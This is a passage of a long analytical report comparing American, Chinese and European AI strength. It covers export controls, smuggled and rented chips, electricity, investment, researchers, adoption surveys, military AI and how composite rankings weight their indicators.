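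For the first few years, Nvidia kept designing chips to fit just under the thresholds, and BIS kept changing the thresholds. The rules of October 2022 limited both a chip's arithmetic speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the originals. Chinese customers bought roughly 240,000 of them in a year, by ChinaTalk's figures. In October 2023 BIS replaced the test of connection speed with one of performance density, which covered both chips, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia then made the H20, which had only about 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200 but high memory bandwidth. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025.

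The US government loosened its rules in January 2026. BIS now reviews sales of the H200 to China case by case and applies a presumption of denial to anything stronger, according to the Compute Law Blog. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in a year would give it more compute than it could make for itself until at least 2028. But the Chinese government discourages companies from buying American chips, to help Huawei, although it made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that Chinese authorities often ignore the black market in restricted Nvidia chips.

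Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips abroad throughout. The 2023 rules barred exports to other countries for entities headquartered in China, but they didn't clearly forbid a Malaysian data centre from renting its chips to a Chinese company. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules. Large numbers of advanced chips soon went to Southeast Asia.

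BIS changed course on 16 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Existing providers have 90 days from 19 November to get one. BIS also claims that renting compute to Chinese companies in this way had been illegal since 2023, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats that claim with some amusement.

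How much the new rule will slow China depends on enforcement. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that every 10% of China's rented compute that the rule blocks would set back the growth of its frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. A six-month delay would therefore require blocking about half of the rented compute. The rule exempts compute that companies use only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose the next video. This could be a large loophole, because one of the region's biggest tenants is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

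### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling makes any national count of chips uncertain, because estimates of smuggling rest on court cases, sellers' advertisements and gaps in trade statistics. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but considered the data probably unreliable. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers that gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

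A single case can change an estimate a lot. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news broke of an alleged plot to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips through the server maker Super Micro. The co-founder charged in the case has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling through 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

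Rented chips cause a different problem. They are legal and easy to find, but the country they are assigned to depends on whether the count goes by location, owner or user. A chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, that an American company owns and a Chinese company rents could count as Malaysian, American or Chinese. Sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

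ChinaTalk now estimates that renting provides about a fifth of China's compute, down from more than a third in its April estimate. If a fifth is abroad and Epoch AI's 10% covers only the rest, China's share is 12.5%, and the American lead falls from 7.2 times China's compute to 5.8 times. Rented chips matter more for frontier training, because many sit in the large clusters it needs. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute China could use for it. The Straits Times reported that a White House official accused Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, of using Nvidia chips in Thailand. The Chinese government has rejected the allegation, and Moonshot hasn't responded.

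### Electricity

China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020 and the United States roughly 200, by Wang's figures. In 2025 alone, China added more than 540 gigawatts and the United States 54, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. Capacity is maximum output. Solar panels and wind turbines, which account for much of the new capacity in both countries, average far less than that over a year.

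The difference in data centres is smaller. China has about 24 gigawatts of operating data-centre capacity, compared with 56 in the United States, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). (ChinaTalk gives the American figure as a forecast for the end of 2026.) The ratio is only 2.3, partly because data centres also house ordinary servers and Chinese chips use more power. Rhodium Group found that Huawei's main system needs 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same work. Rhodium calculates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than twice what it projects for the United States. With Huawei's hardware, the same electricity would do only as much work as about 110 gigawatts would with American hardware.

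Cheap electricity saves little compared with the cost of a data centre. Huawei's Horinger centre cost about $6.4 billion, or nearly $1.3 billion a year spread over five years. Its computers draw 170 megawatts. Running them at full power for a year would cost about $76 million at the price in Ulanqab, a data-centre hub in the same region (0.358 yuan per kilowatt-hour, at 7 yuan to the dollar), and about $170 million at Beijing's price.

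Builders in China typically finish a data centre in 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States, and rarely have to wait for a power connection. If China ever gets enough good chips, it could switch them on quickly. Until then, its extra electricity doesn't help it much.

### Money

American AI firms spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025, according to Rhodium Group. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs projected 2026 capital spending of $764 billion by five American companies and $102 billion by four Chinese ones, a ratio of 7.5 to one. The gap may have narrowed, or the two estimates may cover different companies and kinds of spending. The EU's proposed gigafactory fund is about what the five American companies are projected to spend in 11 days.

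The gap in private investment is much wider. Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese AI, according to Stanford figures cited in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). These figures mostly cover investment in start-ups, so they leave out what Alibaba or Tencent spends from its own profits. They also leave out much of the Chinese state's contribution. One government fund for the chip industry has $47.5 billion, nearly four times China's private AI investment in 2025, although it will spend the money over many years. This ratio is therefore a poor guide to the total resources behind each country's AI.

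Sales may matter more in the long run because they fund future chip purchases. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### Researchers

Most top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and many of them later worked in the United States, according to TRT Haber's *ABD ve Çin arasındaki yapay zeka yarışı*. Wang thinks they move for higher pay, talented colleagues and the greater supply of chips, so the American lead in compute also helps the United States recruit.

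Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as Rogelberg reports, found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year alone. If 100 scholars came in 2017, about 55 came the year before last and 11 last year, so about half of the drop happened in one year. It's too early to know whether that will last. More researchers still arrive than leave, and Stanford describes the United States as home to the most AI researchers "by far". (Wang says China has more, presumably using a broader definition.) Even a complete halt in arrivals would take years to undo that lead, unless people already there began to leave.

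China also depends less on foreign training than it used to. Nearly all the researchers behind DeepSeek's five main papers had studied or trained in China, according to a 2025 study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford. About a quarter had also studied in the United States, and most of those returned to China. A count of researchers by where they work would list those who returned as Chinese and would not show their American training.

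### How a sevenfold lead becomes a lag of months

A country with seven times as much compute as another is only about 25 months ahead, if both use the same methods and increase their compute at the same rate. If the leader has R times as much compute and compute grows by a factor of g each year, the other country reaches the leader's present level after ln(R)/ln(g) years. Here R is 7 and g is 2.5, because new computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

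Chinese models are only about four to eight months behind American ones. One reason is that the effective compute behind the best models grows much faster than the world's supply of chips, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation and use more chips for each training run. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that 16 times the training compute implies a lead of about 13 months, Heffernan reports. That is four doublings at 3.25 months each, which amounts to roughly 13-fold growth in effective compute a year. At that rate, a sevenfold advantage, or 2.8 doublings, is worth about nine months. The Institute thinks distillation recovers roughly half of that gap, which leaves about four and a half months.

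This fits the observed lag well, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the Institute based its estimate on Epoch AI's index, which also supplies some of the lag estimates. More efficient Chinese training methods could explain part of what the Institute attributes to distillation. Rhodium Group says Chinese models have caught up somewhat, even as the infrastructure gap has widened, because of both distillation and more efficient training, along with smuggling and gaps in the controls.

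National totals also include a lot of compute that never trains a frontier model. Most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Some of it recommends videos or answers customers' questions. A country could double its total by adding chips to serve customers and be no closer to a better model. H100-equivalents, which compare chips by arithmetic speed, are a poor measure of how well a chip runs a finished model. China's 1.5 million H20s equal only about 224,000 H100s by that measure, but ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 at this work.

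The lag depends surprisingly little on which count of chips is right. At 3.25 months per doubling, a fivefold lead in compute amounts to a lag of seven and a half months, and a 14-fold lead to about 12, before accounting for any distillation. The capacity to run models, however, grows in proportion to compute. With seven times the compute, American companies could serve seven times as many users, or run seven times as many copies of a model to do research, if their models needed as much compute per answer as Chinese ones. If the Chinese models needed half as much, the American advantage would be three and a half times.

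## Surveys, usage data and field reports on who uses AI

A country can have seven times as much compute as another and still get less out of AI if its offices, factories and armed forces hardly use it. Surveys with similar questions show that American firms use AI more than European ones. Americans are probably also more likely than Chinese people to use it, though there is less evidence for this and some polls show the opposite. China may well be ahead in using AI in factories. Too little information is public about how armed forces use AI to rank them.

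### Three official figures for firms

From December 2025 to May 2026, 17 to 20% of American businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of European firms used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, the European Data Portal reports. China's industry ministry said in July 2026 that AI's "penetration rate" had passed 30% at major large and medium-sized enterprises, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026).

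| Survey | What counts as using AI | Which firms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, to October 2025 | Use "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks | All sizes | About 10% by the end |
| US Census Bureau, since November 2025 | Use in "any of its business functions" in the last two weeks | All sizes | 17 to 20% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | Use of any of eight listed technologies for any business purpose | At least 10 staff | 20% |
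| China's industry ministry, July 2026 | No definition given | "Major" large and medium-sized firms | Above 30% |

These figures don't establish that Europe has caught up with the United States or that China has passed both. The American figure rose from about 10% to 17% in November 2025 only because the Census Bureau changed its question, as the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains. A firm that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Among European firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales, the most common use, and only about 21% use it in production.

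Answers to the old American question can be compared with European data because Eurostat also records whether firms use AI in production. In early 2025 about 7% of American firms did, compared with about 4% in the EU, and only Austria and Sweden were above the American level. The St. Louis Fed economists then estimated how many American firms would have reported using AI if asked Eurostat's broader question. European firms are five times as likely to use AI for any purpose as for production, and applying that relationship to the American 7% gives 34%, about the same as the Netherlands.

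When the Census Bureau broadened its question, it got only half of that. Eurostat's list may explain some of the difference, because a manager who reads "speech recognition" may remember the software that transcribes the firm's calls. The bureau itself has found higher rates in supplementary surveys with more detailed questions. The American rate on Eurostat's question is therefore probably above 20%, but 34% could easily be too high.

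Adoption rates also depend on firm size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, found that 18% of American firms used AI, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. In France, 18% of all firms and 58% of those with at least 250 employees used AI in 2025, according to Lefebvre's *The Share of Enterprises Using Artificial Intelligence Tripled Between 2023 and 2025* (2026). China's 30% covers only large and medium-sized firms, so it might be low by French standards. Eurostat also leaves out some industries. Banking, farming and health care aren't on the list of industries it covers in the method notes to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*.

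Business use of AI varies more among EU countries than it plausibly could between the EU and the United States. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* puts the share of businesses using AI at 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania.

A better comparison comes from a survey by central banks and a university, in which nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries answered the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that AI use was highest in the United States, at 78% of firms. The figure was 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026). Germany is the only EU member in the study and China isn't in it, but it's good evidence that American firms are somewhat ahead of German ones in using AI.

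Other surveys give very different figures depending on whom they ask. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts American adoption at 46.6%, based on spending by customers of Ramp, a corporate payment card company, who may not be representative of American firms. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found 86% adoption among former participants in its training programme for small businesses, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated AI into their core operations. In Europe, The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* reports that 42% of small and mid-sized firms in a survey for the European Commission used AI or "algorithmic management". That is more than twice Eurostat's figure, but it includes software that only helps managers draw up schedules.

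### Surveys of American, European and Chinese users

Surveys of workers also put the United States ahead of Europe. The St. Louis Fed reports that 35 to 40% of American workers use AI on the job. The closest Eurostat figure, from BCCCI's *32.7% of EU people used generative AI tools in 2025*, is 15.1% of everyone aged 16 to 74, including students and pensioners. If about 60% of people in that age range have jobs, roughly 25% of European workers use AI at work.

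Microsoft, by contrast, estimates that 28.3% of working-age Americans use AI, which puts the United States 24th in the world, behind Ireland, Spain and Belgium, according to The Scaffold's *24th place*. The 28.3% figure looks too low. If about 72% of working-age Americans have jobs and 35 to 40% of those use AI at work, then workplace use alone would account for 25 to 29% of the working-age population, leaving almost nobody who uses AI only at home.

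Comparisons between the United States and China disagree even more.

| Survey | Who was counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, 2024 | Business decision-makers who use generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Survey respondents who use AI (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

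The poll with the big Chinese lead came from the software company SAS and a research firm. South China Morning Post's *China leads world in generative AI adoption, underscoring country’s progress* says it covered 1,600 decision-makers in 17 countries and regions, an average of 94 in each. That is enough to detect an 18-point difference, but managers who answer a software company's questions about AI may be unusually keen on it, and more so in some countries than in others.

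CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites McKinsey data in which 25% of respondents in Greater China regularly use AI for work, compared with 15% in North America. North Americans were more likely to use it both for work and privately, by 42% to 31%. The first pair of figures probably covers people who use AI only for work, because the two pairs add up exactly to the totals in the table. On that reading, 56% of respondents in Greater China and 57% in North America use AI for work, so China has no lead.

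Microsoft's estimates rely largely on data from its own products, adjusted for countries where they are less common. The estimates may miss much of what people do with Chinese phone apps, so the true Chinese figure could be well above 15.4%. The Wire China (2026) also reports significantly lower adoption in China than in the United States. Even on Microsoft's figures, China has more users, about 150 million compared with 58 million in the United States. The number of users matters to a company that wants customers, but the share of people using AI is a better guide to how much AI could change the average worker's output.

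None of these surveys measures how much people use AI. In the four-country study, executives used it for about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28% never used it. The consulting firm Accenture found in 2025 that 46% of Chinese firms used generative AI across their operations but only 9% were getting significant value from it, according to Yicai's *Fewer Than One in 10 Chinese Firms Translate AI Adoption Into Productivity*. The four-country study also found little benefit, with 89% of executives saying AI had so far made no difference to productivity.

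### Downloads, paid use and robots

The Chinese official who gave the 30% figure also said that people around the world had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times. That is more than one download per person alive, so it can't be a count of users. One company may download the same model every time it starts a new server, while another may download a model once and serve a million customers. Closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude have no downloads. Downloads can show that Chinese open models are more popular than other open models, but they are weak evidence about Chinese AI as a whole.

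OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models from one account, tracks how much each model is used. Four of its six most-used models in April 2026 were Chinese, according to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. The paper attributes this to their low cost and to programmers' demand for open models to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. However, people who choose OpenRouter are unusually willing to switch models to save money, and its figures exclude customers who buy directly from a developer such as OpenAI.

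Price matters much less to ordinary users. Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones, but RAND (2026) concluded that this didn't meaningfully explain which models people around the world use, since most use free versions. It reached the same conclusion about diplomatic efforts and support for more languages. RAND's finding is compatible with OpenRouter's ranking because a programmer who sends a million requests a day pays for them, while a student asking for help with an essay usually doesn't.

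China's largest lead is in industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new ones in Chinese factories in 2024, more than half the world total, compared with about 68,000 in the EU and 34,000 in the United States. China's much larger manufacturing sector accounts for part of the difference. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and need no AI, so these figures measure automation rather than AI use. But they show that Chinese factories buy new machinery readily and have many machines that AI could later control.

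### The dispute over who is better at applying AI

Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who now runs the Asia Society, said in October 2026 that China was "many steps ahead" in applying AI to the real economy. Foreign Affairs published an article in reply the following month, arguing that the United States has the decisive advantage. Rudd's words here are translated back into English from a Russian version of the article published by Minval, an Azerbaijani news site.

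Rudd pointed to the Chinese government's ambitious programmes. The main one is the AI Plus plan of August 2025, which aims for 70% penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a summary of an article in Foreign Policy, notes that it isn't clear what those percentages measure. If a phone with a voice assistant counts, China could reach 90% without changing how anybody works. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, complains that many claims about China's lead mistake ambitions for achievements and examples for "the whole landscape". Rudd's use of the plan is open to the first objection, because its percentages are targets.

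There are better arguments for his view. Chinese models are cheap, so factories and farms can afford to use them for dull jobs that don't need the world's best model. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models make low-cost AI possible across factories, logistics and robotics. The economist Diana Choyleva, in *China is betting on spreading AI*, gives the example of a robot that vaccinates pigs on a farm in Hebei. The robot uses computer vision to find the right spot near the tail, and 93.3% of its injections in a test succeeded.

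China also has super-apps, such as Tencent's WeChat, which combine messages, payments, shopping and other services. An AI agent inside one could book and pay for a train ticket without dealing with several companies' websites. CFR's *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* calls this a structural advantage and contrasts it with the fragmented American market, where OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had an underwhelming launch. Super-apps can also hinder agents, because Tencent and Alibaba have long kept each other's services out of their own apps. CFR thinks regulators might eventually force them to open up.

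Fortune (2026) describes China as a testing ground for mass use of AI. At one event its reporters met a 41-year-old human resources manager who worried about falling behind and hoped a new tool would find and screen job applicants for her. Reports like this are good evidence of enthusiasm, but they can't show whether people keep using the tools.

The Foreign Affairs article says that Chinese organisations often fail at that stage. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, news outlets reported that hospitals, state companies and local governments were rushing to adopt its model. Analysts later found that many had bought stand-alone machines with the model installed and never connected them to their other software. Some small hospitals had no system to collect the data the model needed, and many, especially rural ones, still wrote patients' details on paper. In the United States, 95% of doctors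 use electronic records, so a hospital can add an AI system that reads a patient's history and suggests a treatment.

The article makes a similar argument about business in general. American companies are more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud computing, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. A small firm whose accounts are already online can start using AI when its software supplier adds an AI feature. A firm without such software would have to build its own tool, which few small firms want to do. According to the article, the excitement in January 2026 over OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, faded in China partly for this reason and partly because the agent had security flaws and performed disappointingly.

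The article also argues that new research reaches American businesses more easily. Between 2015 and 2019, American researchers published more than twice as many AI papers written jointly by universities and companies as Chinese researchers did. China awards more doctorates in science and engineering, about 50,000 to 34,000 in 2022, but only 38 Chinese universities had at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference in 2023 and 2024, compared with 150 American ones. ChinaTalk's *Jeff Ding on US vs China AI* cites Jeffrey Ding, an American scholar of Chinese technology, for the broader idea of a "diffusion deficit", which leads people to overestimate China because they look at what it invents and neglect how well it spreads those inventions.

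Much of this evidence covers the conditions for using AI rather than actual use, and some of it is old. It is also a better guide to AI use in offices than in factories. A country could be weak in sales software but strong in cameras that spot cracks in car parts, because the cameras don't depend on that software. Spending figures may also exaggerate the American lead, because a dollar buys more AI in China. The Economist's *China and America are racing to develop the best AI* (2025) reports that ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao chatbot to 99% below ChatGPT's.

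The dispute would be much easier to settle if the four-country study also covered China, with separate results for factories, offices and hospitals. It would also need questions about which tasks firms use AI for, whether the AI is connected to their records and what they gained from it. If Rudd is right, Chinese firms should report using AI for more tasks than American firms of the same size and industry. If the Foreign Affairs article is right, Chinese firms might be just as likely to report having AI but would use it for fewer tasks. Wei (2026) reports that the Hefei branch of China's statistics bureau has surveyed 200 local manufacturers about AI, but Hefei has a large government-backed AI cluster and isn't typical of the country.

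For now, the Foreign Affairs article has the better case on office work, where the cloud and software figures match Microsoft's estimates. Neither side has produced a comparison that would settle the question for factories.

### Military budgets and procurement

Military AI is harder to compare because armed forces don't answer surveys. The US Department of Defense asked for about $800 million for AI in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But Bloomberg Government's estimate for fiscal year 2020, which Scharre used in his test for an arms race, was $5 billion. A cut of more than 80% in one year is implausible, so the two figures must cover different things.

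Suppose an army buys a $50,000 drone with $500 of software that recognises vehicles. One official might record $50,000 of spending on AI, another might record $500, and a third might record nothing because the contract is labelled "drone". Two countries with identical armies could therefore report AI spending that differs by a factor of 100.

Military budgets also leave out most of the money spent on developing AI, because an army that buys access to a commercial model pays only a small part of what it cost to develop. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budgets of nearly every country.

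For China, researchers have used the notices its military publishes when it buys equipment. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues then at Georgetown University, examined more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. It found 343 contracts for AI equipment, for purposes such as guiding drones and analysing intelligence, and estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That is close to the American request for 2024, but it doesn't show that the two countries are level, because the Chinese figure is an estimate from public contracts and the American one is a request to Congress. China doesn't publish its secret purchases, and a contract shows that the military wanted something but not whether it worked.

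A European total would require adding up the budgets of 27 governments, which may define AI differently. Some of the relevant companies are European, including Germany's Helsing, which has supplied AI-guided strike drones to Ukraine.

Secrecy can make a country look weaker or stronger than it is. A general may hide a system that works so that an enemy can't prepare for it, and exaggerate one that doesn't to frighten the enemy or get more money. Outsiders can't correct for this without knowing which is more common in each country.

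### Ukraine's drones

The war in Ukraine provides more direct evidence, since both sides use their weapons every day. Alina Polyakova, who heads CEPA, writes that AI has raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from as low as 20% to as high as 80%, but she doesn't say who measured this. Kateryna Bondar gave similar numbers in a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, writing that autonomous navigation raised the rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These round numbers look more like estimates from people who build or fly the drones than the results of a controlled test.

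The effect is plausible. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, and Russian jamming often cuts the radio link as the drone gets close. With AI guidance, the pilot marks the target while the link still works, and the drone's software follows the target's image for the last part of the flight.

If success rose from 20% to 80%, Ukraine would need 1.25 drones for each successful strike rather than five. But "as low as" and "as high as" may compare the worst results without AI to the best results with it. If the typical rates were 40% and 60%, the number of drones per success would fall only from 2.5 to about 1.7. "Success" could also mean reaching a vehicle, hitting it or disabling it. The units that get the new drones first may also have better pilots. A fair test would switch the guidance on or off at random for each flight, with the same crews and under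 the same jamming. It should also include drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which can get through radio jamming without AI.

Even a much smaller gain would show that a country can get real military value from AI without building a frontier model. The software that follows a tank across a video image is small enough to run on a cheap chip inside the drone. Ukraine needed it urgently and could find out within days whether a new version worked, which no peacetime army can do. Polyakova calls Ukraine the world's fastest adopter of battlefield AI, which may be true, though Russia has had the same reasons to adopt it and the same chances to test it.

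The example is a limited guide to other kinds of war. Following a target is a narrow task that a small model can do well enough. Finding unknown flaws in an enemy's computer networks is much harder, and the best American models are still far better at it than the models anyone can download. Ukraine also relies on foreign chip suppliers and could lose part of its advantage if they stopped selling to it.

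## National rankings and how their weights decide the winner

Model tests, chip counts and surveys give different pictures of who leads, so several organisations combine such measures into a composite index, which gives each measure a weight and produces a single score. The United States comes first in the best-known indexes, and China usually comes second. EU members rank much lower individually than as a bloc. All of these results depend on the weights each organisation chose, and a fairly modest change to them can produce a different winner.

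### From indicators to a score

People build an index by choosing indicators, putting them on a common scale, giving each a weight and adding up the results.

The choice of indicators can decide a ranking before any weights are set. In 2020 China had 214 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States had 113, but the American machines had more computing power in total. Castro and McLaughlin (2021), in *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation in Washington, used both measures. Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues (2025), in *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, a ranking of 25 countries from Harvard's Belfer Center, use only the number of machines, which they acknowledge overlooks computing capacity built for AI. On their measure China and Europe have similar computing power, although counts of AI chips give China at least twice as much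 as the EU.

A common scale is necessary because nobody can add dollars to research papers. Rosenbach and colleagues use a popular formula that gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 1:

score = (country's figure − lowest figure) / (highest figure − lowest figure)

A country's score then depends on the leader's figure as well as its own. American AI, for example, attracted 23 times as much private investment as Chinese AI in 2025. If the lowest country attracted almost nothing, the United States would score 1 and China 0.04. Private funding makes up 20% of the Belfer Center's AI score, so at that weight the United States would gain a 19-point lead out of 100 from a single indicator. (The published index uses mostly 2023 data and adds some Chinese government funds.)

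Castro and McLaughlin instead divide the points for each indicator in proportion. China's 214 supercomputers, America's 113 and the EU's 91 become scores of 0.51, 0.27 and 0.22. The Belfer formula, applied to the same three numbers, gives China 1, the United States 0.18 and the EU 0. Changing the formula therefore lowers the American score from about half of China's to less than a fifth.

Weights can matter even more. Suppose two invented countries are scored from 0 to 100 on models, private capital and papers. Country A scores 100, 100 and 40, and country B scores 80, 20 and 100. A leads by 80 to 66.7 with equal weights, but B leads by 80 to 64 with weights of 20%, 20% and 60%. If models and capital have equal weights, B wins whenever papers count for more than about 45% of the total.

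Adding up scores also lets a strength make up for a weakness, sometimes unrealistically. B's excellent papers offset its lack of capital, but training a frontier model takes capital as well as research. Rosenbach and colleagues say that a shortage of computing power keeps India and Brazil from using their strengths in human capital and data, but their index still gives both countries full credit for those strengths.

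An index gives national wealth a large weight when many of its indicators rise with wealth, even if wealth isn't on the published list of weights. Many of the Belfer indicators rise with GDP per head, and where data were missing, the team estimated them from figures such as GDP and population.

### Where the main rankings place the three

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes Stanford University's ranking of 36 countries on 42 indicators, which cover research, the economy, education, public opinion and four other areas. In the newest edition, the United States scores 78.60, China 36.95 and India, in third place, 21.59, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. That edition came out in November 2025, but its data run only through 2024, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and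 colleagues, 2025). It therefore leaves out DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 and everything after it.

The Global AI Index, from the British publisher Tortoise Media and The Observer, uses 122 indicators of investment, innovation and implementation. According to Security Informed, some measure a country's total capacity and others measure capacity relative to its population and economy. The relative measures help small, rich countries such as Singapore, which came third in 2025 according to Comland's *Global AI Index 2025*.

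| Ranking | United States | China | EU members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, November 2025 | 1st | 2nd | Scored singly, all below third place |
| Tortoise, 2025 | 1st | 2nd | France 6th, Germany 9th, Netherlands 13th |
| Belfer Center, AI only, June 2025 | 1st | Roughly level with "Europe" | Five members scored together with Britain and Turkey |
| Center for Data Innovation, January 2021 | 1st | 2nd | All members scored together with Britain, 3rd |

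The four rankings agree about first place, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if they didn't share many inputs. The Belfer team, for example, took its count of notable models from Stanford. Its "accuracy" measure, also from Stanford, put France and China well behind the United States. More recent tests put China's best models well ahead of France's.

Even a change of rank between editions can be misleading. *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), placed Britain third, and India took that place a year later. Stanford changed its set of indicators between the two editions, so India may have improved less than its new rank suggests.

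### Papers, patents and notable models

Most indices include counts of research papers. Castro and McLaughlin found 24,929 Chinese AI papers in 2018, 20,418 from the EU and 16,233 from the United States. American papers received 40% more citations than the world average for similar work, EU papers 10% more and Chinese papers 20% fewer. Multiplying each count by its citation rate moves China from first to last, with about 20,000 against about 22,500 each for the United States and the EU.

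China has since improved on citations too, with its share of the 100 most cited AI papers rising from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, according to AI-Radar's *The Global AI Landscape*. But counting papers misses research that companies and armies keep secret, and commercial secrecy is increasing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that industry produces over 90% of notable models and that developers disclose least about the most capable ones. A country therefore loses points in the rankings when its companies stop publishing their best ideas, even as their research becomes more valuable.

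Paper counts are also a poor measure of practice. China published 812 papers on responsible AI in 2025 and the United States 394, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026). These counts don't show whether Chinese companies test their models more carefully. Fattorini and colleagues accept that conference papers don't fully represent responsible AI, so they give that part of their index a lower weight.

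China's lead looks larger in patents than in papers. CIW reports that China holds 74.2% of the world's AI patents, while American patents receive more than half of all citations from later patents. If the two figures cover the same patents, the average American patent is cited at least three times as often as the average Chinese one. Part of the difference could be due to age, since older patents have had more time to be cited.

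A patent count also depends on how much companies gain from filing. A government that subsidises applications will get more of them, including for inventions that nobody intends to use. A company with a valuable training method may prefer not to patent it, because the application has to describe it. International applications cost more, so counting only those leaves out some of the weaker ones. Castro and McLaughlin counted 1,863 international AI patents for the United States up to 2018, 1,085 for China and 1,074 for the EU.

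Counting notable models gets closer to measuring what frontier developers do. Data Party THU, in *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, gives Stanford's figures for 2025 as 50 American models, 31 Chinese, five South Korean and one each from Canada, France and Britain. (AI-Radar gives China 30.) Stanford has relied on a list from Epoch AI, whose staff choose models that advance the state of the art, attract many citations or have historical importance. These criteria are reasonable but require judgment, and the list can't include models that a company or an army never announces.

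The count also gives the best model in the world the same weight as a modest but interesting one. Stanford HAI found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, while the resources behind AI kept growing. If a company replaces three specialised models with one better general model, its country's count falls by two even though the company has made progress.

### Scoring Europe as one country or as many

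Ranking EU members separately makes the EU look weak on any measure that depends on size. Across all five technologies in the Belfer index (AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum), Germany comes sixth and France eighth. Adding the scores of seven countries gives a "Europe" with about half the American total and two thirds of China's. But two of the seven are outside the EU, and the total leaves out 22 EU members.

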